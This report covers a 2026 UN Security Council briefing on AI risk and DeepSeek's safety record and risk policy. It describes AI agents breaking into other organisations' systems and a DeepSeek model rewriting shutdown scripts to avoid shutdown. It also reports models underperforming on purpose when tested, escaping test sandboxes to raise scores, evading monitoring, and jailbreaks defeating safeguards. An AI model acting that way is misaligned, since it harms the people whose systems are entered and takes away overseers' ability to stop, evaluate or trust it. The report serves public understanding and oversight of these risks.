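According to 尚 and 谭, all four briefers told the Council that AI's rapid progress was creating risks that are hard to regulate. The briefers disagreed about who should decide whether a model is safe. Governments disagreed more. Some wanted common global rules, while others did not want any new body above the state to set them.

### Bengio: official permission first

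Bengio spoke first and began with the companies whose chief executives would speak after him. According to Stanciuc, he said that they admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, much the same three threats as in 2025. He had relied heavily on extrapolating past trends then, but this time he could point to the summer's incidents, in which agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human".

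The comparison describes the acts fairly, since breaking into a company's servers is a crime in most countries, but it doesn't settle who should be held responsible. Courts can try a human intruder but not an AI agent, so responsibility falls either on the company that ran the agent or on no one.

Bengio called for the licensing of frontier AI, which would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain models. Governments already require this for new medicines and nuclear power stations. Licensing would shift the burden of proof to the developer, who can otherwise usually go ahead unless somebody shows that it is breaking a law. The proposal fits Bengio's complaint about missing solutions, because if the worst accidents may be irreversible, a rule that applies only after an accident comes too late.

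A licensing office would need some way to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Jack Clark of Anthropic warned the Council in 2023 that rules would fail if nobody could check them against measurements, and Bengio himself says that nobody has a convincing method for making these systems safe. An office that judged applications honestly might therefore have to refuse every one for a frontier model. People who think loss of control is likely may consider that the right result, but it would amount to a pause in frontier development, which governments would have to defend.

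Xinhua reported that Bengio also asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared mechanism for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote technical solutions that make AI "safe by design". He has a stake in the last request because his non-profit, LawZero, works on such designs.

In remarks that BNN Bloomberg carried, he also said he was taking this to the Security Council because it faced "an unprecedented threat" that no member could contain alone. If he is right, even a country with excellent rules is exposed to a careless developer elsewhere. Much of the later disagreement between governments is about whether they accept this.

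### Altman: a strong case, and standards to judge it by

Altman spoke second and said he largely agreed with Bengio. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, Altman named two main dangers, while Bengio had named three. One was that people would lose control of the future to AI, and the other was that AI would give a few people, companies or countries too much power. He did not include deliberate misuse, although France had made it half of the meeting's subject. He may simply have ranked it lower, since ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) described both him and Amodei as warning about AI systems in the wrong hands.

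His strictest statement was that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Taken literally, this would end frontier development, because nobody can show that a new model carries no risk. He proposed a looser rule, under which a company would need strong grounds for believing that people could keep control of a model before it began training it.

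Even the looser rule is demanding, because a developer would have to make its case before training, when there is no model to test. The case would have to rest on earlier or smaller models and on how well the developer's safeguards had worked so far. OpenAI failed to contain its own agents in July, which weakens any case it makes now. If Bengio is right that the companies have no convincing technical solutions, none of them can pass Altman's test today. Altman evidently thinks OpenAI passes, since it goes on training models. He and Bengio agreed on much of the principle but not on whether the leading companies already meet it.

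Altman asked governments for common standards on testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping humans in charge of them, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for fast, accurate incident reporting and a system for classifying incidents. He wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators could warn one another about new vulnerabilities and threats.

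Altman told the Council that standards should not lock in the companies that already lead the field, and that they should support developers of both open and closed models. The promise is sensible, because Clark had also warned in 2023 that firms might capture their regulators. But OpenAI leads the field and had published its own proposal for standards the day before Altman spoke, so how far the assurance can be trusted depends on who else gets to write the standards.

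He also made a broader argument about democracy, saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments had to shape them. He added that countries that compete and do not much like each other had cooperated before when a powerful new technology appeared, and should do so again. He also pointed to OpenAI's announcement that month that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

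### Amodei: start with what everyone can accept

Speaking by video, Amodei gave the Council an example of what AI might do for medicine. Anthropic had announced the discovery of a molecular machine that he said could be a new mechanism for editing genes, with uses in gene therapy. He then named misuse as the first of two major risks, and gave biological weapons as his example. A model with enough knowledge of biology to help design a therapy may also be able to help someone design a weapon. The second risk was loss of control, if the abilities of AI systems grow faster than their developers' ability to control them.

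Amodei made three proposals, according to Xinhua. The first was a set of narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was a system that would let states assess what frontier models can do and check that others were keeping their commitments. The third was a common global standard for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify others of incidents significant to global security.

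A ban on AI-built biological weapons is probably the easiest of these proposals to agree on and would change the least, because the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means. The convention has no inspection system. It also binds only states, whereas many people who worry about AI and biology are thinking of a small group or a single person whom no treaty would deter. The ban's main value might be as a first agreement between governments that agree on little else about AI. It would protect people directly only if states also required developers to test whether their models can help build such weapons and to block that use, which the other two proposals could help with.

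### Delangue: publish what the agents did

Delangue, the only one of the four whose company had been attacked, said the July attack on Hugging Face had shown the need for more transparency and for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents. He argued that companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely closed. One measure he suggested was requiring them to share full agent traces.

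An agent trace is the step-by-step record of a run: the commands the agent issued, the results that came back and usually the reasoning it wrote down. Wijk and colleagues used traces to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which Hugging Face could not have learned from its own logs. Compulsory sharing would let other researchers do similar work without waiting for a company's invitation. But a trace can contain a customer's private data, a company's trade secrets or working instructions for another attack, so the rule would need exceptions, and companies would have a strong incentive to apply them too broadly.

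Delangue also disagreed with the other briefers about the biggest risk. He saw it as the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers might be better equipped than defenders, and that a few companies or countries might have far stronger AI than everyone else. He proposed wider use of open-source tools to spread both AI capabilities and control over them. Hugging Face had relied on an open-weight model to investigate the July attack, but it also hosts open models and would benefit from their wider use.

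He also warned against fear-based narratives, saying that science-fiction imagery and talking about AI as if it were human could frighten the public and should not drive decisions. Much of what the Council heard that afternoon was at odds with this advice. Bengio compared the agents' actions to human crimes. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to the AP report on ABC News.

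Delangue's warning about language is useful, but it does little to answer Bengio's concern, because the attack on Delangue's own company happened however people describe it. Giving everyone the same tools would help defenders against some attackers, but it would not by itself make an agent follow its instructions.

### Who would check?

All four men wanted better reporting of incidents, and Altman and Amodei also wanted common tests. The proposals differ most on who should judge a developer's claim that its model is safe.

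Under Bengio's licensing proposal, an official would judge a model in advance and could refuse it. Altman wanted developers to make the case for their own models, and governments to compare the evidence against shared standards. Amodei wanted states to be able to assess the models directly. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had gone further in an essay on 12 September, where he asked for independent evaluators to get complete access to the leading companies. Delangue put more trust in openness, arguing that if companies share their records, the rest of the world can look for faults.

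Neither Xinhua nor AP reports that Altman or Amodei asked for licences, although AP's headline described the technology leaders as begging the UN to control what they had created. They did ask for international action and said they should not decide alone. But standards, tests and reports would still let the company decide whether to release a model, unless some authority could also block the release.

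Independent evaluation inside the companies has the most practical evidence behind it, because METR and Redwood Research had just tried a version of it at OpenAI. They produced a far more detailed account than the company's critics could have assembled from outside, but their work was limited because they depended on OpenAI's permission. Complete access, of the kind Amodei described, would help with that, but evaluators would still need something like Bengio's licence to be able to stop a release.

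The four also meant different things by reporting. Amodei's notification system would cover incidents significant to global security, which might leave out an agent that broke into a minor website and did no harm. Bengio's common definition would have to specify whether such cases count. Altman wanted secure channels, which limit the audience to those who need a warning, while Delangue wanted the global community to learn from the traces. These last two aims can be reconciled. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately, give it time to fix the problem and then publish. A rule for AI incidents could follow the same order if the private stage had a deadline.

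### The promise to slow down

Altman and Amodei both told the Council that their companies would slow the release of new models if they recognised a threat. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make sure each release was safe, and that he believed the company had the industry's best record of preventing such risks. By then Anthropic had disclosed the four cases in which its models reached other people's systems. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally in the past and would do so again.

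ABC News reported that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. The period was longer than a week, since Amodei's essay had appeared eleven days before the meeting, but the releases are still awkward given these promises.

The releases do not show that either man was insincere, because a model released in September began training earlier and the promise applied only if the company saw a threat. The promise's main weakness is that each company decides for itself whether it has seen one, so outsiders cannot distinguish a company that looked carefully and found nothing from one that preferred not to look. In his essay, Amodei had also made the stricter request that companies improve their models more slowly. Holding back a finished model does not achieve that if the developer keeps using it internally to build the next one. Outsiders could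 check the pace of improvement only with the kind of access that Amodei wanted evaluators to have.

Before either chief executive spoke, Bengio had already answered the companies' claim that they would slow down if they could. He said that "they can" and that "the race is not a law of nature".

Altman in effect agreed with Bengio. He told the Council that competition was no reason for rash decisions, and that OpenAI did not believe it was locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down. If so, OpenAI chooses its own pace, as Bengio said, and can't blame its rivals for it. But Bengio's reply doesn't show how much a single company would achieve by slowing down, since the others might carry on and create the danger themselves. Amodei made this point when he said that managing the risks was bigger than any one company, whatever Anthropic did. This is a good reason to have common rules, but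 a much weaker reason to wait for them before acting.

### France and Britain want common rules

In his main comparison, Barrot said that the world now had to regulate AI, as it had once had to regulate the atom, to gain the most from it and avoid the worst. 尚 and 谭 reported that he urged states to draw up rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. The Chinese term they used for "safeguards" is the standard one for the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The translators may have chosen it for that reason, or Barrot may have had those inspections in mind.

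The comparison works well for the politics but less well for the inspections themselves. Like AI, nuclear technology had peaceful and military uses, and governments that distrusted one another accepted inspection because they trusted it more than a rival's promises. But uranium and plutonium are scarce, hard to make and possible to weigh, whereas a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. The closest equivalent to nuclear material is probably the computing hardware needed to train the largest models, which is expensive, bulky and made by few companies, so an AI inspectorate would most likely have to begin there. Inspectors would also need the cooperation of companies as well as states, because private firms lead the field in AI.

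France had to persuade the Council that AI risks fell within its remit. According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, France argued that AI makes it easier to acquire expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that can be used for peaceful or harmful ends. The Council has dealt with the spread of chemical and biological weapons for decades, and a tool that makes them easier to build clearly affects international security. But this argument supports only the half of France's case that concerns people misusing AI, and does little to support the half about systems escaping human control.

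Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that AI companies' leaders were warning "in stark terms" that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He said governments could not ignore them "because they are right". He wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and its developers are transparent, and to get better at preventing accidents. He argued that people would enjoy AI's full benefits only once proper regulation was in place.

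Britain chose to work through the G20, the group of large economies, which it will lead in 2027. Miliband hoped for a single set of global standards there, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham had called for the same in his first UN speech a day earlier. Stan (2026) notes in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham also used the speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States, whose president rejects the global rules Burnham was asking for.

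Before the meeting, according to Roytburg, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI and warned that the technology could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Neither the United States nor China supported the call.

### The United States: no pause and no new structure

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, speaking for the United States, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI's development or to constrain it with a new structure for global governance. He told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits. He accepted that countries could talk about AI, but the Center on International Cooperation quoted him as saying that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

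Kratsios was restating a position that the United States had held before the briefers spoke and before the summer's incidents. He had put it more strongly in February at a summit in New Delhi, saying that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to an AFP report in SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and centralised control. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented this as a defence of other countries' independence, saying they should reject global governance and pursue "real AI sovereignty" with the help of American technology.

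Kratsios's objection to new global structures is a serious argument against a world regulator. Such a regulator could be slow, could fall under the influence of governments that want AI for censorship, and would itself concentrate power, a danger that Bengio and Altman both named. But most of what the chief executives requested, such as shared tests and quick warnings about incidents, could work through agreements between national bodies, without a central authority. The objection is not a reason for the United States to refuse those agreements.

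President Trump had been blunter the day before in his speech to the General Assembly. He called proposals for international oversight a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, which he had recently begun to call "superintelligence". He also said that the people now predicting that AI would kill everyone were the same ones who had warned about global warming. This argument fails because the warnings about global warming were correct, and because the people now warning about AI include the heads of the companies that would lose most from strict rules.

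Trump's economic argument is stronger. He said he would not stifle the growth of something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. The leading country does have more to lose than the others from a shared limit on the pace of AI development. But Altman and Amodei, who run two of the companies that give the United States its lead, both thought the risk justified international standards. Trump also told the Assembly that his government would be very careful.

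Trump does favour some state control over AI companies. After Amodei's essay, he wrote on Truth Social that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that AI needed no safeguard except a "high IQ" president. In what seems to be the same post, according to Roytburg, he stressed the criminal and regulatory power that his administration already had over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name. Roytburg adds that the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. By holding up a particular model, a government does case by case what a licensing law would do by a general rule. In New York, Trump objected to anyone outside the United States having such a power.

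### China: open models and no "digital hegemony"

Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, said that every country should be free to choose the AI technology it wants. He warned against forming an "us-vs.-them clique" in technology and forcing others to take sides, and accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He said countries should promote open-source models instead. The News International reported that China wanted AI to be a shared asset for all humanity, not a game for rich countries, and wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight.

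China's complaint about hegemony is long-standing policy. A year earlier, at the launch of a UN dialogue on governing AI, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu urged countries to oppose using AI to maintain hegemony and called for all of them to take part equally in decisions, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). Fu repeated the theme to an audience that included many countries without large AI companies. Kratsios was courting the same countries when he offered them a share in the benefits of American AI.

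China and the United States differ on international oversight. China does not oppose it if it takes place within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But China refused to back the mostly European call for binding measures, which suggests that its acceptance of oversight has limits. China may have objected to the call's content, or only to its being drafted outside the UN by a group of like-minded states.

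Fu and Delangue both promoted open-source AI. Delangue wanted defenders and smaller organisations to have good tools, while Fu wanted countries to avoid depending on a rival power. Neither reason addresses the tension between sharing models widely and keeping them under public oversight, which becomes acute once anyone can run a copy.

### Russia and Liberia on whose job it is

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans had to stay in control of what AI does, and called this the first step in reducing the risks. But he said each state should decide for itself which controls it needed. 尚 and 谭 reported that he wanted any international talks to be between governments, include all of them and proceed by consensus. Consensus would let any participant block an agreement. Talks between governments would also leave little room for companies and scientists, although four of them had just briefed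 the Council and knew more about the systems than most of the ministers present.

Russia and the United States both wanted control to stay with national governments, though Russia was more willing to describe the kind of talks it would join. The strongest objection to both positions is Bengio's point that no country can contain the threat alone. The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence for this, because attacker and victim were both American companies and American law could in principle have dealt with it. A better example emerged on the day of the meeting when, according to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. However strictly Australia regulates its own developers, it has little say over how a company in San Francisco runs its agents.

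Lewis Brown, the ambassador of Liberia, one of the Council's ten elected members, said that any technology that affects warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", and that the Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising a common defence. He wanted neither too much regulation nor too little, especially where AI is involved in cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. His claim about the Council's purview is broader than France's. It would also cover computers and satellites, so it is more useful as a reason to discuss AI than as a guide to what the Council should do about it.

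These remarks come from The News International, whose article deserves some caution because it also places the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt at the session, and he is not on Xinhua's list of invited speakers. AP separately quoted Brown that week as warning that hesitation today must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe", which fits the position the newspaper described.

### Who backed what

The table shows positions on four of the proposals. An empty cell means the press accounts above record no clear position from that speaker.

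| Speaker | Common tests or standards | Licensing | Incident reporting | New international body or mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | | For | For, with a common definition | |
| Altman (OpenAI) | For | | For, with secure channels | |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | For | | For incidents significant to global security | |
| Delangue (Hugging Face) | | | For, with full agent traces | |
| France | | | | For, within the UN |
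| United Kingdom | For, through the G20 | | | |
| United States | | | | Against |
| China | | | | Not opposed to oversight within the UN |
| Russia | | | | Wants controls set nationally |

The briefers mostly discussed what developers should be required to do, while the governments mostly discussed who should be in charge. Incident reporting shows this difference most clearly. All four briefers asked for it, and it doesn't require a world regulator. Even a government that thinks the larger fears are a hoax would presumably want to know when AI agents have broken into its computers. Australia's case suggests that governments cannot count on learning of such break-ins quickly. According to The News International's headline, word of the intrusion came only months after it happened.

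## What has DeepSeek said and done about AI risk?

On 3 December 2026, ten weeks after the Council met, DeepSeek published a policy on the most serious risks of its own models. It had no such published policy at the time of the September meeting, when its public record on risk consisted mainly of a safety study of one model, a few general statements, and the results of tests others had run.

### The R1 study

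DeepSeek published the study of R1, the model that had made the company famous, in 2025 in the supplementary material to a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. By then, users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model on the platform, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

DeepSeek's staff listed 28 kinds of harmful content, from ethnic discrimination and gambling to cybercrime and self-harm. They wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each and translated them into English, which gave 1,120 questions in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched human ones in more than 95 per cent of sampled cases.

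DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter that protects its online service. The filter checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, which uses written rules to decide whether to withdraw the answer.

The company then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's restrictions. It collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with the test questions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

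| Model | Ordinary questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba, open-weight) | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |

With the filter, R1 looked very safe against jailbreaks, mostly because it refused 87.3 per cent of the jailbreak questions. Anyone who downloads the model gets it without the filter, and without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to more than four in five jailbreak questions.

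DeepSeek said that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because copies on private computers have no such filter, and it advised other developers to add one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 is also open-weight and did about as well as GPT-4o. DeepSeek's V3 also did far better than R1, so much of the weakness was in R1 itself. The company deserves credit for publishing such an unflattering number.

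DeepSeek reached a more favourable conclusion from a separate test in 50 languages, saying that R1 still had a moderate level of safety without the filter. The unfiltered model scored 74.2 per cent for safety, close to GPT-4o's 75.2 but well behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3. DeepSeek's conclusion is a fair description of how R1 handled ordinary questions, but hardly of how it handled hostile ones.

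One critic of the Nature paper, in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, called the safety evaluation very thorough but objected that it was all static, whereas real attackers look for new ways in. This was true even of the jailbreak tests, which used templates DeepSeek had fixed in advance. The critic also complained that the main text had only one sentence on R1's training data, which said that the data came from the internet.

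A larger limitation is that the study tested only what R1 would say, not whether it would resist shutdown or deceive the people supervising it. This was a reasonable choice for a chatbot in early 2025, but it means DeepSeek's best-known safety work has little bearing on loss of control, the danger Barrot stressed while chairing the meeting.

### General statements and an unpublished evaluation

DeepSeek's staff rarely speak in public. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher, told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, that he was optimistic about the technology but worried about its effect on society, particularly on jobs. Job losses are a serious concern, but a different one from losing control of an AI system.

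The company's written statements were even more general. In a guide to how its models work, DeepSeek describes itself as a research team exploring artificial general intelligence (AGI) and says it wants to spread the technology through openness, transparency and security. It also presents explaining the models to users as a way to reduce the risks of improper use.

DeepSeek may have studied the larger dangers in private. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relayed a 2025 report by the South China Morning Post. The newspaper cited unnamed sources as saying that the company had evaluated its models for "frontier risks", meaning potential threats to public safety and social stability. DeepSeek did not publish the results or comment, and nobody outside the company seems to know when it did the evaluation or what it covered.

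Despite this secrecy, DeepSeek reportedly argued in a paper with Alibaba that leading AI firms should be more transparent and adopt independent verification. The attribution comes from an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, which is a weak source for who wrote the paper. If the attribution is right, DeepSeek was recommending outside checks at about the time it kept its own evaluation private.

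### How capable are its models?

How much harm a model could do depends partly on how capable it is. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the leading American models.

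CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from school testing, which gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The method assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ turns the difference into a probability that is one half when capability and difficulty are equal. On CAISI's final scale, a 200-point advantage triples the odds of solving a task.

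DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, against 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly twelve times as good as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek came close to the American models on mathematics and science questions but fell well behind on a set of difficult hacking challenges, where it solved an estimated 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent.

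According to CAISI, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. But on CAISI's own tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI, an American agency, has an obvious interest in finding that a Chinese model is behind, but it took some sensible precautions. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of them were not public, so developers could not easily have trained their models on the answers. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. And it reported a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

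The lag is only modestly reassuring. If Chinese models stay eight months behind, then by about March 2027 they will match the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The May report covers capability and cost, but not how well V4 Pro's safeguards work. An earlier CAISI evaluation found security and censorship risks in DeepSeek's models, according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds*.

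### Would they let people shut them down?

The best outside evidence on loss of control comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. In November 2026 it published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an evaluation of the August version of V4 Pro. The assessment compared that model with DeepSeek's April version and with three rivals: GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot and GPT 5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

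In all five areas, DeepSeek's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help people with laboratory problems that would otherwise stop them. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods.

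When Concordia AI tested the model without guardrails, however, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases to avoid being shut down. With guardrails, it did so in 12 per cent. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similar results from a Chinese AI-safety group. The group found better safety controls than in earlier versions, but said the latest model could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

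The 40 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the model often recognised that it was taking a test. Concordia AI saw this frequently on some well-known benchmarks, including one for shutdown resistance, and advised caution about those results. A model that believes a scenario is artificial may behave better than usual because it is being watched, or worse because nothing is at stake, so the true rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for anyone who relies on a shutdown script as the last safeguard.

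Concordia AI also tried jailbreaks that testers adapted to the model's responses, which the Nature paper's critic had found missing from DeepSeek's own study. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the biggest improvement in biology. The weakness that DeepSeek had measured in R1 was therefore still present in the much newer V4 Pro, although Concordia AI found V4 Pro substantially safer than its immediate predecessor.

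DeepSeek commissioned this evaluation, so its independence is open to question. According to Concordia AI, the two sides agreed the payment in advance whatever the outcome, and DeepSeek did not review, change or veto the findings. The evaluation also includes a shutdown result that a company would not want to advertise. However, ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's December policy uses categories of red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI therefore took a fee to test a company that uses a standard it helped to write. Auditors in other industries often work this way, but a second tester without those ties would make the results more convincing.

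### An F for safety practices

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade how well AI developers are run, which tests of their models do not show. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave DeepSeek an F, down from a D in the previous edition. DeepSeek scored 0.47 on a scale that runs to 4.3 and came eighth of nine companies.

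Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. One of them was Yi Zeng, who had briefed the Security Council in 2023. DeepSeek failed in four areas: risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and preparation for existential risks. It received a D- in the other two, handling current harms and sharing information. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The American developer xAI and the French developer Mistral also got an F.

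The grades depend heavily on what a company chooses to reveal. A secretive company with good internal practices would score badly, though regulators and the public have little reason to rely on practices that nobody outside the company can see. DeepSeek did not answer the institute's questionnaire, and answering it is one of the indicators. Outsiders also can't check how the panel reached 0.47, because the experts set their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

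The institute recommended that DeepSeek publish a full safety framework, adopt a whistleblower policy and do its own safety research instead of waiting for the government. It called deferring entirely to official guidance "complete passivity". It gave Z.ai and Alibaba the same advice in the same words, which suggests that the panel was partly judging a national approach.

The panel used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. DeepSeek has since published a risk policy and commissioned an outside evaluation, so its safety framework should get a better grade than an F next time.

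### What do Chinese rules require?

The institute thought DeepSeek's rating largely reflected Chinese regulation. China regulates AI services, but its rules on loss of control are mostly guidance.

Companies have to register AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. By April 2025 the register held 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms, according to MEXC. Rejected firms often learn little about why, and the authorities announce approvals mainly in periodic lists. The public can therefore learn from the register that a service has permission to operate, but very little about how safe the underlying model is.

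In December 2024, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers signed voluntary safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. These included testing models for dangers and being more open about safety measures.

The Chinese cyberspace regulator and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents in May 2026. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

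The AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version, is the broadest Chinese document on AI risk. A national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released it on 14 September 2026, nine days before the Council meeting. The committee worked with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

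#### From a distant scenario to reported cases

Official thinking changed quickly across the three versions. The 2024 text said that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. The 2025 text added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle, according to The Straits Times. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpreted that second version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

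TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats the danger as only hypothetical. A box in the text describes models that refused users' instructions to stop and changed or disabled shutdown scripts so they could keep working, models that deliberately did worse on tests when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolated test environments into real systems to raise their scores. The breakouts closely resemble what OpenAI's agents did in July. The committee attributes all these cases to industry reports and names no company.

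Two months later the Chinese tester Concordia AI found the first of these behaviours, interference with shutdown scripts, in a DeepSeek model. Chinese officials had described the behaviour as a known risk before Concordia published a figure for it in the country's best-known model.

The framework also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people may fail to predict or control where this leads. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. It criticizes both closed models, whose safety rules outsiders cannot easily audit, and open models, whose safeguards users can remove.

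#### Does the framework bind DeepSeek?

The framework is guidance and not mandatory law, according to Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law. In an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen said that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, and that companies that follow it may earn more trust from customers.

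Guidance can matter a great deal to a Chinese company that needs the regulator's approval for its services, because officials can judge the company against it. But they do this out of public view, so a foreign government would struggle to tell whether DeepSeek was complying or what would happen if it did not. China has been working on a broader AI law, which could make some of the guidance mandatory. Unlike Anthropic, it has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but its standards let developers commission outside assessments, as DeepSeek did with Concordia AI.

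### The December policy

The policy of 3 December goes well beyond anything DeepSeek had published before. DeepSeek says in the opening lines, which 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reproduced, that a growing body of research suggests the most advanced general-purpose models may already be able to cause "systemic" harm. The policy concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

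These four risks closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and "systemic risk" is the EU's own term. DeepSeek may well have had European regulators in mind as much as Chinese ones.

The company says it will keep releasing open-weight models because openness helps research, the economy and society's defences. But it will now approve releasing a model's weights separately from offering the model on its own website and programming interface, so a model may be approved for the website but not for download. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to release as open weights in all four risk areas, with the service's guardrails removed. That fits the evidence that R1 and V4 Pro were much less safe without their filters.

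The tests will measure what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The distinction between ability and tendency is useful for assessing loss-of-control risk, because many models can deceive and the more urgent question is whether they do it unprompted.

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each area of risk. The table follows the description in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

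| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
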